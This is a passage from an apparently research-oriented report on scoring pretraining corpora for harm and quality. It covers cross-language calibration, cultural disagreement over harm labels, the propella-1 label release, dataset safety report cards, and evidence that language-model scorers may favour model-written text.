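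Llama gave the English, French-book and Italian collections in Common Corpus the highest toxicity scores. Those collections may contain more prejudice and violence, or Llama may detect them more readily in those languages. A developer can't tell which from the scores alone. Scoring translations of the same documents would help, because any consistent difference would have to come from the scorer or the translation.

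Calibration deals with both cases. People who speak each language label a sample of documents under the same rubric, and the developer uses their labels to convert scores into probabilities. If s is the score, σ is the logistic function, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each language, then

probability of harm = σ(a + b × s)

The developer can now apply one threshold to the probabilities in every language, and it will remove more from a language that really has more harmful text. The obstacle is labelling. To check that about half of the documents given a 50% probability are harmful, to within 5 percentage points, the developer needs about 400 labels near that score in each language. That is 8,000 labels for 20 languages and about 724,000 for the 1,811 languages in the web collection that Apertus uses.

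### Whose idea of harm

Calibration assumes that people agree on what the rubric should count. The hand labels for Common Corpus show how easily local assumptions can affect a rubric's scores. An old newspaper column advising women to stay slim by skipping rope received a 3 for gender bias, the same score as text that promotes hatred. Many readers would find the column dated, and some would find nothing wrong with it, but few would consider it that harmful.

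A rubric can also lack a category for a harm. One passage reports that tramps robbed a farmer, and the researchers thought it might encourage prejudice against homeless people. The rubric has no dimension for poverty or class, so they recorded a 1 for bias against people's *origin*. Contempt for a lower caste, a serious matter in South Asia, would have no obvious place either, so a scorer could fully understand a text that expresses it and still give it zeros.

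People from different countries disagree substantially about whether the same text is hate speech, according to work by Lee and colleagues summarised in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on reclaimed slurs. Lee and colleagues traced the disagreement to different readings of sarcasm and to personal biases on divisive topics.

But people also disagree within one language. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a set of posts labelled for hate speech, and found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of 15,383 posts. For 42.6% of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. To show that culture explains a difference in how two countries label harm, a study has to find more disagreement between the countries than within each one.

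Arabic speakers may not share a single view of whether a text is appropriate for their culture. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native speakers rated chatbot responses from 1 (strongly inappropriate) to 5 (fully appropriate) for their culture. In each of the 50 most disputed cases, one person gave a 1 and another gave a 5. One prompt asked for a story about a woman who splits her inheritance equally with her baby brother, where traditional Islamic law would give him twice her share. Two raters gave the response a 1 and the third gave it a 5. The researchers attribute some disputes to annotator mistakes, and they chose these cases for their wide disagreement, so the cases don't represent Arabic speakers' opinions in general.

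### A shared minimum or local rubrics

Some developers would apply one standard to every language, as propella-1 does when it scores its 18 properties in 57 languages. This makes most sense for harms that don't depend on culture. Instructions for making a nerve agent are equally dangerous in Thai and Dutch, and a multilingual model may learn them in one language and repeat them in another. A shared standard also protects people the local majority dislikes. If most annotators in a country consider any favourable mention of gay people harmful, a rubric based on their views would remove such mentions from the corpus.

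The objection to a shared standard for harm is that it is rarely written by everyone it covers. Common Corpus's standard came from a small team working with American newspapers. False flags also do more damage in a language with little text online.

Local rubrics would catch insults that outsiders don't recognise and spare expressions that only sound offensive in translation. *Mind the Gesture* (2025) illustrates the work involved, although it covers hand gestures rather than text. The researchers recruited 268 people from 51 countries. Finding annotators in all 85 countries studied would have been too complex, so they grouped the countries into United Nations subregions and collected five labels from the relevant subregion for each pair of a gesture and a country. They also asked annotators whether *others*, including members of minorities, might take offence, which gives less weight to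 the annotators' own prejudices.

A web page's language is also a poor guide to its culture. A page in Portuguese may come from Brazil, Portugal or Mozambique, and one in Spanish from any of about 20 countries, so one rubric per language would still impose some people's standards on others.

*Surfacing the Unsaid* (2026), which labels unstated emotion in Chinese, suggests extending its scheme to other languages by keeping the overall framework while adapting the labels and rechecking the boundaries between them in each culture. Harm labels could similarly use shared definitions for threats, incitement and dangerous instructions, and local definitions for insults and taboos. A developer could remove text that meets a shared definition but only tag text that meets a local one, so that no text would be deleted over a disputed judgment about offence.

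The compromise seems most reasonable, but it has not been tested in pretraining. In a small test, several native speakers from different countries could label 1,000 flagged pages in each of a few languages under both rubrics. If labels from the two rubrics differed no more than labels from two annotators using the same rubric, local rubrics would not be worth the extra effort.

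## Scores published with open corpora

A developer who removes pages before releasing a corpus makes disputed judgments about harm for later users. Releasing scores with the text lets those users apply their own rules. In 2026, Idahl and colleagues used one of their propella-1 models, which come in sizes of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, to label just over three billion documents, and published the labels.

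### Eighteen labels for each document

The models label 18 properties of a text in six categories: completeness and length, document type, quality and usefulness, audience and purpose, safety, and the places the text concerns. None of the properties covers the moral values a text expresses. The closest is commercial bias, which measures how much commercial interests affect a text's objectivity. The table lists the properties that bear most on harm and quality.

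| Property | Levels |
|---|---|
| Content safety | Safe, mild concerns, NSFW, harmful, illegal |
| Personal data | Absent, present |
| Content quality | Excellent, good, adequate, poor, unacceptable |
| Information density | Dense, adequate, moderate, thin, empty |
| Educational value | High, moderate, basic, minimal, none |
| Reasoning | Analytical, explanatory, basic, minimal, none |
| Commercial bias | None, minimal, moderate, heavy, pure marketing |

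On the safety scale, "NSFW" (not safe for work) covers explicit sex, graphic violence and graphic medical descriptions, "harmful" covers hate speech and dangerous instructions, and "illegal" covers terrorist content and child exploitation. Annotators have to consider context and intent, so a historical discussion of a sensitive topic should get "mild concerns", and keeping only "safe" documents would remove some of these discussions.

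The scale does not separate kinds of harm, so a developer who wants to treat hate speech differently from a guide to self-harm needs another scorer.

Each model writes its labels as JSON, a text format made of named fields. The serving software enforces a fixed list of fields and permitted values during generation, so a model cannot skip a property or invent a category, but the labels can still be wrong. In the model card, Idahl and colleagues show the output for a document that consists of "Hi, its me Max." The model labelled it good in quality, dense in information and containing personal data. The last label follows the rubric, which treats the names of private individuals as personal data, but a first name alone identifies almost nobody. A developer who removed every document with that label could lose a lot of ordinary conversation.

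### Agreement with one commercial model

Several large language models labelled the training documents for propella-1. The providers' content filters sometimes blocked problematic documents, so the team labelled a small number by hand. These hand-labelled documents probably include some of the most important examples for a harm score.

The team then tested its models on 3,000 documents, using Gemini 3 Pro's labels as the reference. For the 11 properties with ordered levels, including content safety, it used a weighted form of kappa in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance between two labels. Calling an illegal document "harmful" costs 1 unit, and calling it "safe" costs 16. Personal data has an F1 score. For the five properties that allow several labels at once, the measure is the overlap between the two sets of labels. If K is the average weighted kappa, F the F1 score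 and J the average overlap, then

overall agreement = (11K + F + 5J) / 17

The 4-billion-parameter propella-1 model scored 0.779, the 1.7-billion one 0.737 and the smallest 0.729. The largest beat Gemini 3 Flash and every open model in the comparison, although it received a prompt of about 800 tokens and those models received the full rubric of about 14,000.

Idahl and colleagues chart their models' agreement with Gemini on each property and conclude that the models do well on all of them. For anyone who wants the labels for harm, the safety result is more useful than the overall score, which averages 17 properties and barely depends on safety. A model whose agreement with Gemini on safety was no better than chance could still score 0.779 overall if it averaged 0.828 on the other 16 properties.

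The test may also have included few harmful documents. If the sample had the toxicity rates that Mendu and colleagues found on the web, it contained 63 to 123 toxic documents, which is one or two per supported language. That is too few to show whether the safety label works in Thai or Finnish. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that their single-language samples may be too small to detect differences in reliability.

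The results show that a small model can reproduce most of Gemini's labels cheaply. They are weaker evidence that propella-1 labels documents better than Gemini 3 Flash, because propella-1 was trained on large models' labels and may have picked up tendencies that Gemini 3 Pro shares. The team raises this possibility and did not compare the model's labels with human ones. It also has not tested whether filtering with the labels improves a trained model, which it calls the most important next step.

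### Which documents have labels

On one H100 processor, the largest model labels 27 documents per second, or a million in 10.3 GPU-hours. The smallest model has about a seventh of the parameters but is less than twice as fast at the same numerical precision. In one job, 3,936 older A100 processors labelled about 500 million documents in roughly 3.5 hours. That is about 13,800 GPU-hours, close to the 13,500 expected from the team's speed test.

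| Source | Languages | Documents labelled |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-2 (web pages) | German, Spanish, French, Italian, Swedish, Finnish | 1,633 million |
| HPLT 3.0 (web pages) | German, Finnish | 695 million |
| FinePDFs | English and 14 other European languages | 365 million |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part (web pages) | English | 156 million |
| SYNTH (model-generated text) | Several | 78 million |
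| finewiki (encyclopedia articles) | Several | 43 million |
| German Commons | German | 36 million |

About 40% of the documents are German. The release has almost no ordinary English web pages, because its only English web crawl is the part of Nemotron-CC that another classifier had already rated highly. A developer who wants safety labels for unfiltered English pages has to run the model on them.

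The models can process up to 64,000 tokens, far more than most distilled classifiers. But Idahl and colleagues recommend cutting documents off at 50,000 characters, or roughly 8,000 words, which means a harmful chapter late in a book would not affect the book's label.

### Signals in other corpora

*RedPajama* (2024) describes RedPajama-v2 as a corpus published with precomputed signals so that users could filter it themselves and build their own subsets. eBay did this for its own language models. According to *LiLiuM* (2024), the company wanted more text than the 575 billion English tokens in an existing filtered corpus, and needed other languages too. It used the signals to imitate the filters of several earlier corpora, including C4, and used precomputed signatures to find near-duplicates.

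*DataMan* (2025) rates documents from 1 to 5 on each of 14 criteria, then samples training data by rating while keeping subjects balanced. It also tested perplexity as a replacement for the ratings, because a language model can calculate it without a rubric, but perplexity was a poor approximation of every criterion.

| Corpus or project | Size | Signals | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| propella-1 | 3 billion documents | 18 properties | Language model with 4 billion parameters |
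| RedPajama-v2 | Over 100 trillion tokens | Quality signals and duplicate signatures | Text statistics and small models |
| Dolma | 3 trillion tokens | Toxicity tags | fastText |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* | 24 trillion tokens | 12 categories | Language model with 0.5 billion parameters |
| *DataMan* | 447 billion tokens | 14 quality criteria | A model trained to rate text |

*Essential-Web v1.0* has 23.6 billion documents, nearly eight times as many as the release that Idahl and colleagues describe as the largest open set of labels covering several properties.

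The propella-1 and Dolma labels measure harm directly. RedPajama-v2 provides a cruder signal, a count of words from a public blocklist. *Essential-Web v1.0* has no harm category, but one of its page types is "Adult / Pornographic". The published example for that type, "Justice Potter Stewart quotes", is a joke about the American judge who wrote "I know it when I see it" instead of defining hard-core pornography, so it gives users little idea of what qualifies a page for the label. Essential AI also removed most pages with more than ten blocklisted words, whereas C4 allows none, and exempted pages that looked like mathematics or code.

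### Why a quality score can hide harm

Imagine an essay arguing that the government should expel the marsh families, the invented minority in the earlier passages about mob violence. It has footnotes, historical comparisons and no spelling mistakes. The propella-1 rubric defines quality by writing, substance and presentation, so an annotator could reasonably call the essay excellent. A padded but harmless recipe page would score lower. Give each label a number from 0 to 4, with 4 as the best:

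| Property | Essay | Recipe page |
|---|---|---|
| Content quality | 4 | 2 |
| Information density | 4 | 2 |
| Reasoning | 4 | 1 |
| Educational value | 1 | 2 |
| Content safety | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 2.8 | 2.2 |

The essay ranks higher even though the average includes safety. Safety would need more than twice the weight of each of the other properties to reverse the order, and a weight that large would also raise the scores of empty but harmless pages. With separate labels, a developer can instead require at least adequate quality and at most mild safety concerns, which keeps the recipe and rejects the essay.

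Real quality filters can favour harmful text in this way, as both of those that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested did.

An annotator model might also give the essay a low quality score because of its message. That would help a developer who had no harm label, but the score would be harder to interpret because it could reflect either poor writing or objectionable politics.

### Report cards for whole corpora

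Maini and colleagues proposed a simpler kind of disclosure alongside SafeLM, a Data Safety Report Card to be included with every release of a training dataset. The card would show how a sample of documents is distributed across the six harm scores and how often phrases associated with 14 kinds of harm appear per million tokens.

The phrase counts are easy to reproduce because the paper prints the lists in full. But many of the phrases are poor evidence of harm. The list for suicide and self-harm includes "do it yourself", "give up" and "suicide hotline", so a corpus would look more harmful if its makers added home-repair guides or pages that help people in crisis. The list for hate includes "hate speech" and "racist propaganda", terms that critics of hateful writing use far more than the people who produce it.

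Maini and colleagues found fewer of these phrases in the parts of their data with lower harm scores, so the two halves of the card are broadly consistent. They also found that rewriting reduced the counts, but this is weaker evidence that the text became safer, because rewriting can lower a phrase count just by changing the wording.

The score distribution depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier performs as badly elsewhere as it did in the audit on Dolma 3, most documents at the top levels could be false alarms. Card makers could have people check a sample of documents at each level and print the estimated precision beside each bar.

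### Changing thresholds, auditing and reuse

Someone with document-level scores can change the threshold without rescoring the documents, but the score format limits how finely they can adjust it. The propella-1 safety scale has five levels, which allow only four cutoffs, and the published annotations do not include probabilities. *Deep Ignorance* used a probability cutoff of about 1%, which cannot be applied to these five labels.

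Published labels also make it easy to compare corpora. Idahl and colleagues found that 21.4% of the German documents in FinePDFs were of excellent quality, compared with 2.4% in FineWeb-2. They also examined 10,000 documents from each of the five quality tiers in Nemotron-CC. Even the "high" tier contained incomplete texts and heavy marketing, which Nemotron-CC's single quality score did not capture.

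Some audits need the text that a filter would reject. Deas and colleagues estimated that 0.18% of RedPajama-v2 documents were in African American English, the highest share of any corpus they examined, partly because its makers had filtered little. By contrast, Essential AI's quality rules removed about a third of the remaining English documents before labelling began, so nobody can use the labels to study the discarded documents.

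The best evidence that reusing labels saves work comes from mathematics. Essential AI built a 29-billion-token mathematics dataset by filtering on its existing labels, and estimates that writing such a filter takes under 15 minutes. It then continued training copies of a partly trained 2.3-billion-parameter model for 80 billion tokens, each on a different dataset, and tested them on grade-school maths problems. The copy trained on the label-based dataset scored 21.3%, compared with 26.4% for FineMath 3+, 14.6% for OpenWebMath, another specialised dataset, and 4.8% for ordinary filtered web text. The makers of FineMath 3+ had trained a special classifier and run it on 7.1 billion documents. A harm researcher could save effort by reusing labels too, but only if the published labels cover the relevant harm.

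### Inherited errors and old definitions

Developers who reuse the same labels also reuse their mistakes. If five teams each built a harm scorer, a page on breast cancer that one team wrongly removed might stay in another's corpus. With one shared set of labels, it could disappear from all five. Averages can hide these weaknesses. The small labelling model behind *Essential-Web v1.0* agrees well with larger models on average, but it agrees with them least on the label a developer would use to remove badly extracted pages.

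Definitions also go out of date as slurs change meaning and countries change their laws. If a developer narrows the definition of "harmful", only the documents already labelled harmful need rescoring. A broader definition could apply to any document, and rescoring all three billion would take about 31,000 GPU-hours at the H100 speed.

Labels can also become detached from the text they describe. Essential AI reduces this risk by calculating each document's identifier from its text. If someone edits a page, the identifier changes, and the old label no longer matches.

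### An index to harmful text

A list of documents to remove can also help people find those documents. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their safety and personal-data labels in this way. They argue that the risk is limited because the release contains labels and short descriptions but not the documents.

This is only partly reassuring, because each record includes the identifier of its source document, and the team designed the release so that users could match the two. Each record also has a one-sentence summary, which lets an English speaker search pages in languages they can't read. The labels would narrow a search through three billion documents, although the text was already public and false alarms would make any list of dangerous pages less useful. Personal data may be the greater concern, since the rubric's examples for that label include leaked databases.

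Publishers could reduce the risk by merging "harmful" and "illegal" into a single exclusion label and leaving out the summaries of those documents. Developers could still remove the documents. Researchers who wanted to audit the distinction would need the full labels, which publishers could share on request.

### What others can reproduce

Anyone can rerun propella-1, because the team released the models, the prompts, the full rubric and the software settings. Rebuilding it would be harder, because the paper lists the languages and sources of the training documents but not how many there were or which large models labelled them. The test used Gemini 3 Pro as its reference, a commercial service that Google can change or withdraw.

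*Essential-Web v1.0* is easier to rebuild because Essential AI names the open model that labelled its training examples and publishes the filtering rules, prompts and training settings. eBay lists its signals and thresholds, so another team can apply the same filter to RedPajama-v2.

Accounts conflict on which classifier scored Dolma for toxicity. Stranisci and colleagues tested a fastText classifier from the corpus, while Maini and colleagues refer to a RoBERTa model from 2019. The two kinds of classifier can give the same page very different scores, so developers should confirm which one produced Dolma's tags before reusing them.

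## Do scorers prefer text written by models?

The propella-1 release includes labels for 78 million model-written documents from SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages, described in *It's All Training* (2026). A team from the company Pleias and several European universities made SYNTH by having language models turn 58,698 Wikipedia articles into questions, reasoning and answers. SYNTH scored at or near the top of every comparison the team ran. Its text may be cleaner and more educational than most human writing, or scorers trained on models' judgments may favour models' prose.

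### SYNTH's scores

Under propella-1's labels, SYNTH scored higher than the other open corpora on quality and educational value. Only SYNTH and FineWiki, a corpus of human-written Wikipedia articles, reached the top of the scale on safety and integrity.

To check whether propella-1 was simply giving high scores to an encyclopedic style, the team also ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier on 100 English documents from each of six corpora. They averaged the scores from up to four 512-token stretches of each document.

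| Corpus | Mean score (0 to 5) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SYNTH | 2.23 | 2.10 to 2.35 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 1.72 | 1.56 to 1.88 |
| FineWiki | 1.64 | 1.49 to 1.79 |
| Common Corpus | 1.49 | 1.36 to 1.62 |
| FinePDFs | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.49 |
| FineWeb | 1.21 | 1.09 to 1.33 |

SYNTH's lead is too large to be sampling error, and FineWiki's third place suggests that an encyclopedic style alone is not enough for a high score. But people wrote FineWiki, so a classifier biased towards model-written text would also rank SYNTH above it. Even SYNTH's average score is well below 3, the threshold for FineWeb-Edu.

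The two scorers are not fully independent either, because large language models labelled the training documents for both. A simple way to write a scorer's output is

score = q + b × m + e

where q is the document's real quality, m is 1 if a model wrote it and 0 if a person did, b is the scorer's preference for model-written text, and e covers its other errors. A second scorer helps to expose e, since two scorers seldom make the same random mistakes. If both learned a similar b from their annotators, however, they will agree with each other no matter how large b is.

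### Learning from model-written examples

Some scorers may learn to prefer model-written text from their training examples. For *GneissWeb*, IBM trained a fastText classifier on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 of bad. Of the good examples, 190,000 came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, stories and how-to articles written by the language model Mixtral. The other 10,000 were web pages that a larger Mixtral model rated highly, and the bad examples were all web pages that it rated poorly. If people wrote all the web pages, a classifier could label 97.5% of the examples correctly just by detecting whether a model wrote them.

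Despite the shortcut, models with 1.4 billion parameters scored 2.73 percentage points higher on 11 benchmarks when trained on GneissWeb than when trained on FineWeb. But the classifier was one of several filters, so this result doesn't show how much it contributed.

IBM also used the classifier from *DataComp-LM*, which was trained on more varied good examples. These examples combined OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of mostly model-written instructions and answers, with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The human posts weaken the link between model authorship and the "good" label, but they don't remove it, because the bad examples were ordinary web pages.

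There is direct evidence that training text can create a preference for model-written text in embedding models, the kind of model behind the FineWeb-Edu classifier. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested embedding models that search for passages answering a question. Each passage had a human original and a version reworded by Llama 2. After fine-tuning on human passages, the model Contriever ranked the human version of the correct passage first for 41.7% of questions and the Llama version first for 14.6%. After fine-tuning on the Llama versions, the figures were 22.1% and 36.7%. Most of the other models also favoured Llama's wording after training on it, although they had shown no consistent preference before any fine-tuning.

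A developer can avoid the shortcut by having the same author write the good and bad examples. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data*, did this for documents that combine text and images. They had Claude 3 Sonnet write 80,000 texts at four levels of quality, so the classifier could infer almost nothing about a text's quality from its authorship. However, text that a capable model writes badly on purpose may not resemble the bad text that people publish.

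### Familiar phrasing and disclaimers

Annotator models may prefer model-written text even without being given examples. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied self-preference, where a model rates its own text above text that people consider equally good. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then judged their own summaries against each other's and against human-written ones. In paired comparisons, all three favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternative was human-written. When they rated summaries one at a time, as a corpus scorer does, they tended to score human summaries lower than model-written ones, although Llama 2's ratings differed little. The comparison did not include human ratings of quality, so the human summaries may have deserved some of their low scores.

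Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, found that having one company's model score text from another's would probably not remove the bias towards model-written text, because models favour each other's writing as well as their own. The analysis covers 21,828 choices between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, film or research paper. The same five models wrote the model descriptions and made the choices. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while people did so 36% of the time. After allowing for how popular each model's text was in general, and for how often each model chose model-written text, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6).

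It is not clear what the models are responding to. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which model judges gave higher scores to more predictable text, whoever wrote it. But predictability did not explain the preferences of the embedding models that Xion and Nejdl tested, which gave the more predictable version of a passage the higher relevance score only about half the time.

A harm rubric can also favor habits common in chatbots' writing. The SafeLM rubric, for example, rates mild medical advice as less safe if it lacks a disclaimer. A model that rewrites such a page may add a line telling readers to consult a doctor, which lowers the harm score even if the advice is unchanged. A lower score after SafeLM's rewriting could therefore be partly due to added disclaimers. Deleting the disclaimers and scoring the pages again would show how much they affect the score.

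### The case that the text is better

SYNTH may deserve its scores. Most of its source articles are ones Wikipedia's editors consider especially important, and its makers never had to deal with advertisements, pornography or comment sections. FineWiki reached the same level on safety with human-written text, so a preference for model-written text isn't needed to explain SYNTH's safety score.

Its lead on educational value is harder to interpret. A question with a worked answer may well teach better than an encyclopedia entry on the same subject, and the FineWeb-Edu rubric is supposed to reward that. The lead could therefore come partly from format, partly from clearer writing and partly from bias.

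*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that when capable models judged answers, much of their preference for their own was justified because those answers were better. But when their own answer was worse, stronger models favoured it more strongly than weaker models did. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this bias. A distilled classifier can't do that, but the model that labels its training examples can.

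### Matched pairs

To separate bias from quality, researchers can compare two texts with the same content, one by a person and one by a model, and have both people and scorers rate them without knowing who wrote which. If people and scorers favour the model's text equally, it is probably better. Any extra preference among the scorers suggests bias:

excess preference = (scorer's rating of model text − scorer's rating of human text) − (people's rating of model text − people's rating of human text)

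*AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) is the closest published test, and a later version of the paper supplied Żatuchin's data. For 109 products, GPT-4 reduced each human advertisement to a list of features, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote new descriptions from the list. The same two models wrote new abstracts for 100 research papers from the full text without the original abstract. Eight models then chose which product to buy or which paper to include in a literature review. Research assistants compared the same kinds of text without knowing which a model had written. The table shows how often each group chose the model's version, leaving out people who had no preference.

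| Model-written text | People | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 product descriptions | 34% | 52% to 79% |
| GPT-4 product descriptions | 30% | 53% to 95% |
| GPT-3.5 abstracts | 53% | 50% to 67% |
| GPT-4 abstracts | 65% | 52% to 82% |

For products, people preferred the human text by about two to one while the models preferred the model-written version, so better writing probably doesn't explain the models' preference unless they detected something people missed. For abstracts, people also preferred GPT-4's version, and the models' preference was often only a little stronger. The size of the bias apparently depends on the kind of text, so one correction for a whole corpus would be too large for some documents and too small for others. Laurito and colleagues describe the human test as preliminary, and neither the people nor the models were rating the text as training material.

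In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected human comments on YouTube videos and had language models write comments on the same videos. They joined the comments into longer documents and applied filters like those used for GneissWeb. Human and model-written comments received similar educational scores, which is some evidence against a general preference for model-written text. However, nearly all comments score low on an educational scale, so any difference would be hard to detect. The comments also shared a subject but not the same content, so they were not true matched pairs.

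No published study appears to have fully tested whether the scorers that developers use for pretraining corpora give higher scores to text written by models. Researchers could take a few hundred human-written web pages of varied quality and have several models rewrite each one, keeping the facts, length and structure. They would also need human editors to rewrite the same pages, because any careful revision might raise the score. If the difference in score between the model and human rewrites of a page had a standard deviation of 1 point, researchers could estimate the average difference to within about 0.1 points from 400 pairs of rewrites.

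Hiding the author's identity may not be enough to make the human ratings blind. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators told human text from model-written text with an average accuracy of 87.6% across nine languages. They did not always prefer the human text, especially when they couldn't tell where it came from, so a rater's guess about the author might influence the rating. Researchers could check for this by asking raters to guess whether a human or a model wrote the text after they score it.

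### High scores and useful text

Even an unbiased score for each document would not show how useful a corpus is as a whole. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had a Mistral model write textbook chapters on topics drawn from web pages. Models trained only on these chapters were notably worse at predicting unseen text (they had higher validation loss) than models trained on unfiltered Common Crawl. The researchers did not score the chapters for educational value, but the chapters would probably have done well on the FineWeb-Edu rubric, which rewards clear explanations with examples and exercises.

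The validation text covered Wikipedia articles and 14 kinds of English writing from the Pile, and a model trained only on textbooks will predict most of these badly. But a 1-billion-parameter model trained on one-third textbook chapters and two-thirds web text did better than one trained on web text alone once the training data exceeded about 20 billion tokens. With two-thirds textbook chapters, it did worse.

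Evidence on SYNTH itself is mixed. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens from different corpora and averaged their results on 12 benchmarks.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| *DataComp-LM* web pages | 13.77 |
| FineWeb pages with an educational score of 4 or 5 | 11.82 |
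| Cosmopedia | 10.33 |
| SYNTH | 10.03 |
| FineWeb pages with an educational score of 0 or 1 | 8.83 |

Cosmopedia, the source of most of GneissWeb's good examples, did worse than two selections of ordinary web pages. Within FineWeb, though, training on pages with higher educational scores produced a better model, so the score is informative about usefulness.

The SYNTH team reached the opposite conclusion about its own corpus. Its 600-million-parameter model averaged 42.2% on multiple-choice tests, compared with 26.1% for an identical model trained on FineWiki and 25.1% for one trained on educational PDFs. The choice of test probably accounts for much of the disagreement. SYNTH consists of questions and answers, and the team tested its model in that format, while the other two models had only brief post-training to learn it. Niklaus and colleagues instead had each model complete text after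 seeing three examples.

Repetition across documents is another reason scores can fail to reflect how useful text is for training. Niklaus and colleagues had two small models turn web pages into mathematics problems. Every Qwen 3 output they examined had the required problem and solution, compared with 68% of SmolLM2's, yet training on SmolLM2's text gave better results. Of 1,000 Qwen 3 outputs, 115 began with identical wording, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. A scorer that judges one document at a time would probably prefer Qwen 3's tidy answers, and it cannot detect that thousands of others are nearly the same.

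### The feedback loop

A preference for model-written text would matter more as such text became more common on the web. If a filter keeps a share kₘ of model-written pages and a share kₕ of human ones, and p is the share of pages that models wrote, then

share after filtering = p × kₘ / [p × kₘ + (1 − p) × kₕ]

If models wrote 20% of the pages, and the filter keeps 15% of those and 10% of the human-written pages, the model-written share rises to 27%. Developers then train new models on the filtered corpus, and people use those models to write more web pages. Developers also use them to label documents and write examples of good text for the next scorer, which could strengthen the preference for model-written text. Xion and Nejdl warn of a similar loop in search, where systems trained on model-written pages might increasingly rank human-written pages lower.

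If a filter keeps a fixed percentage of pages, such as the top 10%, a growing supply of high-scoring model-written pages will push out human-written pages whose scores have not changed. Writing that chatbots seldom produce, such as dialect or blunt personal accounts of violence, might be among the first to be dropped.

The full loop is still a prediction. Kang and colleagues studied a single round of training on model-written text and found no decline with reworded web pages. Mixtures with textbook chapters, however, showed patterns consistent with model collapse. This is the loss of quality and variety that can occur when models train on other models' output.

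A developer could monitor the loop with a fixed set of human pages written before chatbots became common. Tripto and colleagues used human comments from 2018 and 2019 because they predate widespread chatbot use. If each new version of a scorer gave these pages lower scores, the standard would be moving away from human writing. Keeping human text in the mix also improves the trained model. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a set of model-written tutorials with ordinary web pages with high educational scores, the average benchmark score rose from 12.32 to 14.30.
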